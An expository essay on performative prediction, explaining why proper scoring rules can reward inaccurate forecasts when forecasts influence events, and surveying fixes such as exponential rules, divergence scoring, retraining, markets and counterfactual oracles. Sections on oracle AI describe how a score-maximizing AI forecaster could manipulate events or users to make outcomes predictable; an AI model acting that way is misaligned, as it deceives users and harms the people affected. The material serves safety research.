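If Alice's chance of promotion is 1 − x/2, where x is her credence that she will be promoted, only a credence of 2/3 is correct, yet a credence of 5/8 has a higher expected Brier score. Similarly, a forecaster paid according to a proper scoring rule can sometimes expect to earn more from an incorrect report than from a correct one. Oesterheld and colleagues worked out when this happens and how large the error can be.

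Let S(p, q) be the expected score of report p when the event has probability q. A weather forecaster takes q as given and chooses p to maximize S(p, q). A forecaster with influence chooses p to maximize S(p, f(p)), where f(p) is the probability of the event when the forecaster reports p. Oesterheld and colleagues call a report that maximizes S(p, f(p)) performatively optimal. They count a report as honest if it is a fixed point of f, so that f(p) = p. They assume that the forecaster knows f and that the buyer doesn't.

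### Deriving the gap

By Gneiting and Raftery's theorem, a strictly proper rule with a smooth G gives report p the score

G(p) + G′(p)(y − p),

where G is the strictly convex curve of honest forecasters' expected scores. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), so G′(p) = 2p − 1, and multiplying out gives −(p − y)² when y is 0 or 1.

To get the expected score of a forecaster with influence, replace y with f(p):

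E(p) = G(p) + G′(p)[f(p) − p].

Its slope is

E′(p) = G″(p)[f(p) − p] + f′(p)G′(p).

If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope there is zero, so

p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p).

The left side is the error in the report. On the right, f′(p) is the forecaster's influence, or how fast the event's probability changes with the report. G′(p) is the forecaster's stake in the event, which is the score if the event happens minus the score if it doesn't. For example, a report of 0.7 has a Brier score of −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't, so the stake is 0.4. G″(p) measures how severely the rule penalizes errors, since a small error of size d lowers the expected score by about G″(p)d²/2. The error in the report therefore grows with the forecaster's influence and stake, and shrinks as the penalty becomes more severe.

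For the Brier score, the formula becomes

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 1/2).

A forecaster without influence has f′(p) = 0 and reports the truth. Alice's chance of promotion is 1 − x/2, so f′ is −1/2 and the solution is 5/8. This credence is lower than her resulting chance of promotion because lowering it makes promotion, which is already likely, even more likely.

### An honest 0.70 and a profitable 0.85

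Suppose that donors give more to a candidate who is ahead in the forecasts, so that the candidate's chance of winning is

f(p) = 0.7 + 0.3(p − 0.7).

Suppose that publishing a forecast p of a candidate's chance of winning makes the actual chance 0.49 + 0.3p, so each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.3 of a point to the chance. The only accurate forecast is then 0.70. But the expected Brier score is best when 0.7(p − 0.7) = 0.3(p − 0.5), which gives a forecast of 0.85. With that forecast, the candidate wins with probability 0.745, so the forecast is 10.5 percentage points too high.

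Boeken and colleagues split the expected Brier loss into two parts, which show where the gain comes from. The first is the squared error (p − f(p))². The second, f(p)[1 − f(p)], is the loss that even an honest forecaster would expect because the event is uncertain.

| Report | Chance of winning | Loss from error | Loss from uncertainty | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
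| 0.80 | 0.730 | 0.005 | 0.197 | 0.202 |
| 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| 0.90 | 0.760 | 0.020 | 0.182 | 0.202 |
| 1.00 | 0.790 | 0.044 | 0.166 | 0.210 |

The score rewards a forecaster for matching the event's probability and also for making the event easier to predict. In this example, exaggerating makes the forecast less accurate but the election more predictable. Raising the report from 0.70 to 0.71 adds only about 0.00005 to the loss from error and cuts the loss from uncertainty by about 0.0012. Exaggerating further stops improving the expected score at 0.85, where another small increase would add as much loss from error as it removed from uncertainty. A forecaster who reports that victory is certain has the same expected score as an honest one.

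The two-sum formula for comparing acts gives the same result. If the chance of winning were fixed at 0.745, reporting 0.85 instead of 0.70 would lower the expected score by 0.009. But the higher report raises the chance of winning by 0.045, and someone who reports 0.70 scores 0.4 more if the candidate wins than if the candidate loses. This second term adds 0.045 × 0.4 = 0.018, so the forecaster gains 0.009 overall.

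Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld give a financial analogy in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (2022), the forum post that led to the paper. Maximizing a proper score is equivalent to trading securities that pay $1 if the event happens, where the scoring rule determines how many are for sale at each price. Suppose the event has probability 0.70 and a trader already owns 100 of these securities. Buying one more at 72 cents would raise the probability to 0.71. The trader expects to lose a cent on the new security but gain a cent on each of the other 100, so the purchase is worthwhile. The trader's last price is therefore not an honest estimate of the probability.

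The post is about oracle AI, a proposed kind of AI that makes forecasts but doesn't act on the world in other ways. People have hoped such a system would be safer than one that pursues goals. But if it chose forecasts to maximize a proper score, it would have a reason to steer events towards whatever it could predict best. Ensuring that the only correct forecast is harmless wouldn't be enough, because the system might score better by reporting a different one.

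### Choosing among several correct forecasts

The bank-run example has three correct forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. An honest forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.09 at 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.24 at 0.6. A forecaster who considers only correct reports would therefore never choose 0.6, and would be indifferent between 0.1, where the bank is probably safe, and 0.9, where it will probably fail.

The post proves that under any strictly proper rule, any other correct forecasts on at least one side of a given correct forecast have higher expected scores. If the rule treats the two outcomes symmetrically, correct forecasts further from 1/2 have higher expected scores. Other rules can favor one outcome. For example, G(p) = p² gives the Brier score plus a bonus of one point if the event happens. A weather forecaster can't affect whether the event happens, so the bonus doesn't change which forecast is best,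 and the rule is still strictly proper. But a newspaper that can affect the event would expect a score of 0.81 from a correct forecast of 0.9 and only 0.01 from a correct forecast of 0.1.

The newspaper can get an even lower expected loss by publishing an inaccurate forecast. Under the ordinary Brier score, its best report is 1, meaning that a run is certain. The probability of a run is then 0.946, and the expected loss is 0.054. The logarithmic score rules out a report of 1, because the penalty would be infinite if no run occurred, but the best report is still about 0.97, which makes the probability of a run about 0.94. Neither score measures what happens to the depositors' money.

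### How often is honesty optimal?

Proposition 1 of Oesterheld and colleagues shows that choosing a better scoring rule, or forecasting only when the forecast's influence is limited, is not enough in general to avoid the problem. For any strictly proper rule and any probability p\* strictly between 0 and 1, there is an influence function whose only fixed point is p\* but under which some other report has a higher expected score. This is true even though the function always moves the event's probability by less than the change in the report. The proposition also holds for more than two outcomes.

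The proof begins with the function f(p) = p, which makes every forecast correct. Since G is strictly convex, some other report p′ has a higher expected score than p\*. The proof then shifts f slightly towards p\*, so that p\* becomes the only fixed point. The report p′ is now slightly inaccurate, but if the shift is small enough, its expected score is still higher than that of p\*. For example, f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p has its only fixed point at 0.5, where the expected Brier loss is 0.25. Reporting 1 makes the probability 0.95 and the expected loss 0.05.

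This example also shows that a report can satisfy the gap formula without being the best one. At 0.5 the forecaster's stake is zero, so the formula holds, but 0.5 has the lowest expected score of any report. The same thing happens in Leap.

Proposition 1 does not settle whether such cases are rare. The gap formula implies that an honest report p strictly between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if f′(p)G′(p) = 0. Either f′(p) = 0, so a small change in the report has no first-order effect on the event's probability, or G′(p) = 0, so the forecaster gets the same score whether or not the event occurs. Under the Brier score, G′(p) = 0 only at p = 1/2.

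Theorem 2 shows that if f is drawn at random, then with probability 1, no fixed point that gives every outcome some chance is performatively optimal. The theorem assumes that the scoring rule is strictly proper and twice differentiable, and that f is drawn from a distribution over functions with continuous second derivatives. It also assumes that at each report, the value of f and its rate of change in any direction have a bounded joint density, so no particular combination of the two has positive probability.

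The theorem depends heavily on the density assumption, which excludes ordinary weather forecasting. There f′ is exactly zero, and a randomly drawn function has no chance of being exactly flat. The theorem is therefore best read as a claim about forecasts that have at least a little influence. It also doesn't give the size of the error, which may be too small to matter when the forecast has very little influence.

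### How large can the error be?

Theorem 3 gives an upper bound. Suppose that f, G and the gradient of G are differentiable at a performatively optimal report p, and that the gradient g(p) increases there at a rate of at least γ > 0 in every direction. Then

distance from p to f(p) ≤ (influence at p) × (length of g(p)) / γ.

For two outcomes, this is the gap formula with an inequality, so it also covers reports of 0 and 1. The proof considers moving the report a little towards f(p), which the forecaster can always do. If p is optimal, that move can't raise the expected score, so the gain in accuracy can't exceed the loss from changing the event's probability.

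If a change in the report never moves the event's probability by more than L times as much, a Brier forecaster's error in a binary forecast is at most L/2. So with L = 0.3, the forecast is off by no more than 15 points. For n outcomes, the bound is L√((n − 1)/n), where the distance between two forecasts is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their probabilities. (With two outcomes, this distance is √2 times the difference in p.)

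Theorem 4 makes the same assumptions and adds that L is below 1, so there is exactly one fixed point. The distance from the best report to that fixed point is at most the bound in Theorem 3 divided by 1 − L. In the election example, the error is 0.105 and the distance to the honest forecast is 0.105/0.7 = 0.15, so both bounds hold with equality.

Dividing by 1 − L makes the bound weak when L is close to 1, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no better general bound exists. Their proof uses a function whose graph runs just above the diagonal and then becomes flat. In one version, f(p) = 0.024 + 0.97p up to p = 0.8, and f(p) = 0.8 after that. The only correct forecast is 0.8, with an expected Brier loss of 0.16. But a report of 0 makes the event's probability 0.024, so the expected loss is only 0.024. This report is almost accurate, although it is 0.8 below the only correct forecast. So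 a buyer who finds that a forecaster's reports closely match the observed frequencies can't conclude that the forecaster didn't affect those frequencies.

The size of the error also depends on the rule. For the logarithmic score, the gap formula becomes

p − f(p) = f′(p) · p(1 − p) · ln[p/(1 − p)].

In the election example, the best report is then about 0.79 instead of 0.85, and the chance of winning is about 0.73. The post's rule of thumb is that, for linear influence functions with slopes up to 1/2, the largest error under the logarithmic score is roughly a fifth of the slope.

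Small errors can still be serious when the event is rare. If the correct forecast is 0.01 and the slope is 0.3, the best report under the logarithmic score is about 0.0029, which makes the true probability about 0.0079. The report is half a percentage point too low, but someone using it to decide whether to insure against the event would underestimate the probability by a factor of nearly three.

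### Simulations with linear influence

Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with a linear f to see how close real errors come to the bounds. For binary forecasts, they varied the slope from 0 to 1 and the fixed point over all possible positions. Under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, the two bounds were tight for slopes up to 0.5, meaning that for each of these slopes, some position of the fixed point produced the largest error the theorems allow.

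For the Brier score, the pattern changes at a slope of 0.5 because the expected score has a single peak below that slope and curves upwards above it. Once it curves upwards, the best report is always 0 or 1. The largest possible error is half the slope for slopes up to 0.5, where it reaches 25 percentage points, and it shrinks for steeper slopes. With a slope of 0.9, for example, declaring an event certain makes it at least 90 per cent likely, so the declaration is off by at most 10 percentage points.

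They also simulated forecasts with five outcomes, using 1,000 randomly generated linear functions. They stopped 52 runs that took more than two minutes, leaving 948. The mean distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, and the median was 0.076. A distance of 0.1 corresponds to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The best report was farther from the fixed point, with a mean distance of 0.152.

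The general bounds were loose here, exceeding the actual errors by an average of 0.404. Errors correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from the uniform distribution over the five outcomes (0.41) than with the strength of the forecast's influence (0.31). This fits the stake's role in the formula, because a Brier forecaster who gives every outcome the same probability has no stake in which one happens.

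A linear model is enough to show that the bounds can't be improved for moderate influence, and that large errors can occur with ordinary influence functions. Its results also apply to some curved functions, because the gap formula uses only the value and slope of f at the best report. But the model usually has just one fixed point, so it can't represent a choice between one fixed point where a bank is safe and another where it fails.

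The average error of 0.100 isn't a reliable estimate for real forecasts, because it depends on how the functions were drawn. The paper's figures imply an average influence of about 0.56, on a scale where 0 means none, and probably few newspaper forecasts have that much influence. The simulated forecasters also knew f exactly and calculated the best report. Someone who had to guess how readers would react might exaggerate by the wrong amount, or decide exaggerating wasn't worth trying.

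### Audits and manipulation

Chan asks whether the threat of an audit would keep such a forecaster honest. In his model, the event has a probability p before anyone makes a forecast, and he counts any report r other than p as manipulation. The forecaster receives a strictly proper score minus an expected fine, which is zero at r = p and grows as r moves away from p.

He considers two kinds of influence. Under "drift", the new probability is αr + (1 − α)p, so a higher forecast makes the event more likely. This is the linear model again, with p as the fixed point. Under "reversion", an extreme forecast makes the event less predictable, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win don't bother to vote. The new probability is a weighted average of 1/2 and p, with weight 4(r − 1/2)² on 1/2.

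Chan proves that under either kind of influence, reporting p is optimal only if p is 0, 1/2 or 1, however large the fine. (For drift, he assumes that α isn't zero.) The fine can't remove the incentive completely because the expected fine is flat at p. A small step away from p adds almost nothing to the expected fine but still changes the event's probability.

Larger fines reduce the exaggeration. With the Brier score, drift of α = 0.3 and p = 0.7, Chan's formula gives a best report of 0.85 without a fine, as in the election example. If the expected fine is the squared distance (r − p)², the best report falls to 0.743, and with a fine ten times as large it falls to 0.706. A buyer could get close to an honest forecast by auditing, but the auditor would need to know p, or at least recognize reports that were far from it. Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as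 the true probability.

Chan's definition of manipulation is reasonable for drift, where reporting p leaves the probability at p. It works less well for reversion. If p is 0.7, reporting 0.7 lowers the event's probability to 0.668, so the report is wrong. The only correct forecast is about 0.675, which the definition counts as manipulation. Without a fine, the Brier score favors a report of about 0.648, which makes the event's probability about 0.683. The forecaster understates the probability because a forecast closer to 0.5 keeps the event more predictable. An auditor who fined every departure from 0.7 would discourage both this report and the correct one.

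## Can a different scoring rule or training method restore honest forecasts?

A buyer who can't reduce the forecaster's influence can still change the scoring rule. At the report p that maximizes the forecaster's expected score, the error is f′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p), where G(p) is an honest forecaster's expected score. Under the Brier score, G′/G″ is p − 1/2, which can be as large as one half. A rule with a smaller ratio would bring the best report closer to the truth.

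### An exponential scoring rule

Oesterheld and colleagues use G(p) = e^(Kp), where K is a number that the buyer chooses. The first derivative is K times G and the second is K² times G, so G′/G″ is 1/K at every report. If the event's probability never moves by more than L times the change in the report, the forecaster's error is at most L/K. The buyer needs a limit on the forecaster's influence but doesn't have to know the influence function. The forecaster receives

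e^(Kp) · [1 + K(1 − p)] if the event happens, and

e^(Kp) · (1 − Kp) if it doesn't.

Their Theorem 5 shows that a buyer can make the error in a two-outcome forecast as small as it likes. If L is below 1, the buyer can also bring the report as close as it likes to the only fixed point.

In the election example, publishing p makes the candidate's chance of winning 0.49 + 0.3p. The only correct forecast is 0.70, but the Brier score favors a report of 0.85. The exponential rule does better:

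| K | Best report | Chance of winning | Error | Cost of an error at 0.9 relative to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.743 | 0.713 | 0.030 | 3,000 times |
| 30 | 0.714 | 0.704 | 0.010 | 26 billion times |
| 100 | 0.704 | 0.701 | 0.003 | 6 × 10³⁴ times |

The drawback, shown in the last column, is that the penalty for misreporting an event's true probability p by a given amount is proportional to e^(Kp). With K = 30, if an error costs a forecaster $1,000 when the probability is 0.9, the same error costs about four millionths of a cent when the probability is 0.1, so the forecaster has almost no reason to work hard on the second forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that an AI model trained with such a rule may be much worse at predicting probabilities near 1/2 than near 2/3.

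Their Theorem 6 shows that every rule with this kind of guarantee has unequal stakes. Suppose a proper rule keeps the error below ε whenever the influence is at most L. Compare the cost of misreporting by 4ε/(L + 1) at different probabilities between a and b, where a is at least 3ε and b is at most 1 − 4ε. The largest cost is at least

L/(2L + 6) · [3(L + 1)/(L + 3)]^((L + 1)(b − a)/(8ε) − 5/2)

times the smallest. For probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4 and L = 1, this ratio is about 7 if the buyer tolerates an error of one percentage point, over 1,100 for half a point, and about 5 × 10²⁰ for a tenth of a point.

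The theorem is less discouraging when influence is weaker. With L = 0.3 and a tolerance of one point, the formula gives a number below 1, so it rules nothing out. The exponential rule is also more lopsided than necessary. With G(p) = e^(K(p − 1/2)) + e^(−K(p − 1/2)), the error is still at most L/K, but the stakes are lowest at 1/2 and rise equally on both sides. For K = 30, a small error is then penalized about 80,000 times as heavily at 0.9 or 0.1 as at 0.5, which is still impractical but far less extreme than 26 billion.

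When there are several correct forecasts, the exponential rule strongly favors the highest one, because G rises with p. In the bank-run example, K = 30 leads the newspaper to report about 0.94, which makes the probability of a run about 0.92. Replacing K with −K reverses the preference, so the best report is about 0.08 and the probability of a run is about 0.09. A buyer who knows which outcome is worse could choose the sign of K that makes it less likely, but the forecaster would still be selecting among forecasts for a reason other than accuracy.

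### Three or more outcomes

The exponential rule works because, with two outcomes, the report can only move up or down. With three outcomes, it can also move along a contour where G doesn't change.

Suppose an honest forecast gives three candidates chances of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Suppose also that publishing a forecast that moves some probability from the third candidate to the second raises the leader's actual chance by half the amount moved and lowers the other two equally, perhaps because the third candidate's supporters give up and back the leader. If the forecaster reports 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the actual chances become 0.65, 0.175 and 0.175, and the expected Brier loss, summed over the candidates, falls from 0.56 to 0.54. The loss falls because slightly misreporting the split between the other two adds very little to it, while any increase in the leader's chance reduces it in proportion to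 the increase.

Making G steeper doesn't solve this, because it increases the gain from misreporting along with the penalty. A rule can penalize sideways errors heavily only where its contours bend sharply, and a contour that surrounds a large part of the triangle of possible forecasts can't bend sharply everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues formalize this in Theorem 7, proving that for any given limit on influence, there is a level of error that no proper scoring rule for three outcomes can rule out.

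That level may be small. When L is close to zero, the proof establishes a minimum distance of only about 0.013L between the report and the resulting probabilities. The Brier score guarantees a distance of at most about 0.82L. The theorem rules out a perfect rule, but a better rule for three outcomes might still guarantee a much smaller distance than the Brier score does.

### A fixed fee and an audit

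Chan takes a different approach, in which the forecaster's pay doesn't depend on the event at all. The buyer pays a constant fee k and fines the forecaster an amount c if an audit finds a misreport. If D(r, p) is the probability of failing the audit after reporting r when the original probability was p, the forecaster expects

k − c · D(r, p).

Chan assumes that D is lowest at r = p. The constant fee does not depend on the report, so even a tiny fine makes honesty best. Combining the same audit with a proper score failed because a small change from the honest report could raise the expected score while barely changing the expected fine.

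The difficulty is the audit, because an auditor who already knows p doesn't need the forecaster. In Chan's more realistic example, investigators subpoena a financial institution's documents to find out whether it misreported an economic figure. They could similarly compare a published forecast with the forecaster's private estimates. This might catch a lie, but it wouldn't reward the forecaster for doing the research that good estimates require. Chan also says it is unclear how anyone would impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

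### Scoring only the error

A buyer can also compare the report with what happens after publication. The expected Brier loss is the loss from error, (p − f)², plus the loss from uncertainty, f(1 − f), where f is short for f(p). Misreporting can lower the expected loss by reducing the uncertainty term, so Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the error term, which they call the performative divergence. It is zero for a correct forecast and positive for any other.

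The buyer doesn't know f, but can estimate the divergence if the same forecast produces several outcomes. Let m be the fraction of n outcomes in which the event happened. The obvious estimate, (m − p)², is too high on average, because m differs from f by luck. That luck adds f(1 − f)/n to the expected result, so Boeken and colleagues subtract an unbiased estimate of it:

estimated divergence = (m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

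If the forecast was 0.6 and the event happened in 7 of 10 cases, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.21/9, or about −0.013. True divergence can't be negative, but an unbiased estimate of it must sometimes be negative. With two cases and a correct forecast of 0.6, the estimate is 0.36 if the event never happens, −0.24 if it happens once and 0.16 if it happens twice. The average of these estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is zero.

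Two or more cases give a forecaster who maximizes expected payment a reason to be honest, though a risk-averse forecaster might still want many more. The correction also matters less as the number of cases grows. In the election model, if the buyer used ten outcomes and scored the forecaster by (m − p)² alone, the best report would be about 0.712, compared with 0.85 under the ordinary Brier score.

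The method suits forecasts that apply to many similar cases, such as a published complication rate for a hospital's next hundred operations, but not a forecast of a particular election, which happens only once. The outcomes must be independent draws from the distribution that the forecast produced. Boeken and colleagues also require that a correct forecast exist. None exists in the outbreak example, where policymakers react at a threshold of 1/2, so the method can only identify 1/2 as the least inaccurate report.

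Divergence scoring treats all correct forecasts alike. The newspaper would get the same score for 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so it has no incentive to cause or prevent a bank run. Dropping the second part of the Brier loss also removes the reward for telling cases apart. If it rains on 30 per cent of days and the buyer pools the days on which the forecast was the same, someone who announces 0.3 every day scores as well as someone who can tell wet days from dry ones.

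### Retraining until the forecast is stable

Changing how a system learns is an alternative to changing its score. Perdomo and colleagues set out the theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020), using the case of a model that affects the data it is later trained on. They distinguish performatively optimal reports from performatively stable ones. A stable report p\* has the highest expected score when the probability it produced, f(p\*), stays fixed:

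S(p\*, f(p\*)) ≥ S(p, f(p\*)) for every report p.

Under a strictly proper rule, the best report when the probability is held constant is that probability. A report is therefore stable exactly when it is a fixed point, meaning that it equals the probability that results from making it.

Oesterheld and colleagues describe the difference as a game. One player chooses p and receives S(p, q), while the other chooses q and receives S(q, f(p)). If they choose at the same time, they are in equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing only their own choice, only when p = q = f(p). If the player choosing p moves first, it can expect the other to answer with q = f(p), so it chooses the performatively optimal report. In the election example, p is 0.70 when they choose at the same time and 0.85 when the player choosing p moves first.

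One way to look for a stable report is to retrain the model repeatedly, each time deploying it and refitting it to the resulting data. For a single probability, each round replaces p with f(p). Starting from 0.85, the election forecast moves to 0.745, 0.714 and 0.704 as it approaches 0.70.

Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence for models with many parameters under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least γ > 0 in every direction. Its gradient must change by at most β times any change in the parameters or the data. The data distribution must shift by less than γ/β times the change in the parameters. For a Brier forecast of one event, γ and β are both 2, so the last condition requires the influence to be below 1, the same condition that Banach's theorem uses.

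The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that there is no guarantee if any of the three conditions fails. A stable point may still exist. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one exists when the loss is convex and continuous, but *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review of the field, points out that convexity isn't enough to find it.

Retraining on data from earlier rounds, not just the latest, can help forecasts converge. If Alice's chance of promotion is 1 − x when the forecast is x, retraining from 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. But pooling equal amounts of data from those two rounds gives an average promotion rate of 0.5, which is the fixed point. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove that methods that combine data from earlier rounds converge for a broader class of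 problems than ordinary retraining, and find that they converge faster on several benchmarks. Boeken and colleagues show that one round can be enough for conditional forecasts, if the conditions account for all of the forecast's influence and every condition has some chance of arising.

### Is a stable forecast a good one?

*Performative Prediction* shows that all stable and optimal points are close together if the loss is strongly convex and doesn't change too fast with the data. Retraining then also gives a model with nearly the lowest possible loss.

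*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that this isn't true in general by constructing problems where retraining converges, but the unique stable point has the highest loss of any model. In these examples the influence is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, which for the Brier score is between 1/2 and 1. The earlier function f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p is such a case. Retraining leads to a report of 0.5, which has five times the expected loss of a report of 1.

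Whether this counts against stability depends on what the model is for. A company that wants to minimize its losses may be right to prefer the optimal point. Someone who wants an honest forecast should prefer 0.5, since the lower loss at 1 comes from making the event almost certain. Either point can be bad for the people affected, and in the bank-run example retraining can settle at 0.9.

### Which training methods exploit influence?

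Two systems trained with the same scoring rule on the same events can learn different reports. Suppose that a system forecasts p, observes the outcome y, and adjusts p in the direction that would have improved its score for that outcome. Under the Brier score, the slope is 2(y − p), which averages 2[f(p) − p]. For any smooth proper rule, the average slope is

G″(p)[f(p) − p].

The full slope of the expected score has a second term, f′(p)G′(p), which accounts for the report's effect on the event. This method omits that term because it treats y as fixed data. At a report of 0.85 in the election example, the candidate wins only 74.5 per cent of the time, so training pushes the report down towards 0.70.

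A system that learns by trial and error still includes the term. Reinforcement learning with policy gradients tries different reports and makes those with higher scores more frequent. The scores reflect the report's effect on the election, so the system moves towards 0.85. Oesterheld and colleagues expect the same from a system that tries random reports and learns the average score of each. The incentive can also return if engineers test many learning algorithms and keep the one with the highest total score. They may select one that exploits its influence, even if they designed each update to ignore it.

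These conclusions come from analyzing the update rules, not from training a predictor and observing what it does. Oesterheld and colleagues note that learning may fail to converge, and that a trained model may pursue a different objective in new situations. The convergence conditions in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* don't settle whether a model will do the latter, because they concern where repeated retraining ends up. A capable predictor might understand how its forecasts affect events even if its training never rewarded it for using that knowledge.

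### Low regret and small traders

Regret measures how much better a learner could have done. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the learner with an expert who sees each report p and knows the probability f(p) that results from it, but not the outcome. The expert does best by reporting f(p), so under the Brier score the learner's expected regret in each round is (p − f(p))². Divergence scoring estimates the same quantity.

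Under some continuity and boundedness conditions, average regret provably goes to zero exactly when average error does. The reports needn't converge, and could keep switching between several fixed points. But the result depends on how regret is defined. If each expert were scored on the outcomes its own report would have caused, a learner would need performatively optimal reports to have no regret. The theorem also doesn't provide a learning method, and regret would be hard to calculate directly without knowing f.

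Markets can reduce the incentive by dividing the influence among many people. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, each trader submits a probability and receives a proper score for it, and the market publishes a weighted average. A trader with weight w has only w times the influence of a lone forecaster, and the limit on their error shrinks in proportion. With equally weighted traders and Brier scores, the election model gives these equilibrium forecasts:

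| Number of traders | Market forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.755 |
| 10 | 0.709 |
| 100 | 0.701 |

The result requires every trader to be small. If one trader has a large weight, the small traders will still predict the event accurately, but the large trader can move the published average away from the truth. People might then prefer the small traders' reports, as Oesterheld and colleagues remark, but if everyone used those reports, they would gain the average's influence on the event. The model also leaves out traders with a stake in the event, such as a campaign that gains more from a favorable forecast than it loses on its bets. Like the other methods that find fixed points, the market doesn't ensure a desirable one when there are several.

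### Forecasts that nobody reads

The remaining proposal removes the forecast's influence on the events that determine the score. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a "counterfactual Oracle", an AI system that answers as if it expected nobody ever to read its answer. Their concern is that an oracle could manipulate its users through its answers, possibly to gain more control over the world. (They also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which limits the damage by restricting how much information the answer can carry.)

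*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains the mechanism. A separate subsystem occasionally triggers an "erasure event", which keeps the answer from the users. The oracle's score depends only on those occasions. If erasure has probability e, and the predicted event has probability q when nobody reads the answer, the expected score is

e · S(p, q).

Here q doesn't depend on p, so the ordinary proof of propriety applies and the best report is q. This holds for any number of outcomes and any influence function. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram of two worlds in which the actual world doesn't affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world.

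The forecast is then honest about a world in which nobody saw it, which can be what the user wants. In the outbreak example, no public forecast is correct. But if policymakers wouldn't introduce distancing without a forecast, a counterfactual oracle would report that an outbreak is certain. The policymakers would read this report and prevent the outbreak. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* argues that people who ask about future risks want this kind of self-defeating prediction.

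A user who wants to know what will actually happen gets a worse answer. Suppose the candidate would win with probability 0.60 if nobody saw a forecast. The oracle reports 0.60, but the candidate's chance rises to 0.67 once people read the report. The exponential rule and retraining would both bring the report closer to the truth here.

If erasures happen 1 per cent of the time, a thousand questions provide only about ten scored answers, and users never see those ten. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model of the world that the system uses for planning. Users would then see every answer, but the system could no longer check its answers against real cases in which nobody read them.

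The guarantee also depends on complete erasure. If an operator reads the answer anyway and acts on it, q depends on p again. The guarantee can also fail over a series of questions if the system cares about its total score, because an answer that people read today could make the world easier to predict when a later answer is erased.

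## How should forecasts be scored when they decide what is done?

A counterfactual oracle describes a world in which nobody reads its forecast. But policymakers deciding whether to introduce social distancing need to know the probability of an outbreak if they introduce it and if they don't. A set of forecasts with one for each action is a conditional forecast. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which predicts global temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution.

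Conditional forecasts can be correct even when no ordinary forecast is. In the outbreak example, where policymakers react at a threshold of 1/2, no single number is correct. But a forecaster can say that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. The policymakers then choose distancing, no outbreak follows, and the forecast is still correct. The forecast affected whether there was an outbreak, but it didn't change either of the two conditional probabilities. The driver in the parking example used a similar fix, replacing "smashed" and "intact" with the ways the hooligan might respond to each act.

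### When each forecast has a fixed target

The repair works if the forecast influences the outcome only through the action, and nothing else connects the action to the outcome. The first condition would fail if an alarming forecast persuaded people to stay at home whatever the policymakers did, because the probability of an outbreak without distancing would then depend on the forecast.

The second is less obvious. Suppose the public never hears the forecast, but the policymakers also see hospital reports that the forecaster doesn't. If they introduce distancing despite a reassuring forecast, the reports were probably bad, but if they do so after an alarming one, the reports may have been ordinary. The probability of an outbreak given distancing therefore depends on the forecast, because the forecast affects what we can infer about the hospitals from the decision.

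Theorem 1 of Boeken and colleagues concerns someone who knows only which variables can influence which others, not how strongly. If this causal structure guarantees that the forecast carries no information about the outcome once the action is known, a correct conditional forecast always exists. Otherwise, at least one model with that structure has no correct forecast, though others may still have one. The bank-run example has three correct forecasts without any conditioning.

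The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes a professor who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant but doesn't specify what to order. A forecast that the professor won't enjoy one of them could lead the professor to order something cheap there and have a disappointing lunch. The forecast would then have influenced its own outcome through a choice that the list left out.

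### A lie that nobody tests

A proper scoring rule may fail to reward honesty even when the forecaster's report doesn't change any of the conditional probabilities, because the report still changes which conditional forecast is scored.

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed this in 2010. In a version of their example that Boeken and colleagues use, a project succeeds with probability 0.5 under one action and 0.25 under another. The decision maker takes whichever action has the higher forecast, and pays the forecaster a Brier score for that action alone. Suppose the forecaster is honest about the second action and considers two reports about the first:

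| Report for the first action | Action taken | Chance of success | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | First | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | Second | 0.25 | −0.19 |

The lie raises the forecaster's expected score and halves the chance of success. Nobody can detect the lie from the forecaster's record, because the decision maker takes the second action, which succeeds a quarter of the time, as forecast, and nobody finds out what the first action would have done.

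Switching to another symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can't solve the problem. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no such rule both ensures that this action is the best one and gives a single forecaster a strict incentive to forecast it honestly. As in the bank-run example, a symmetric rule rewards predictability, so when the outcome of the best action is as uncertain as a coin toss, the forecaster would rather be scored on almost any other action.

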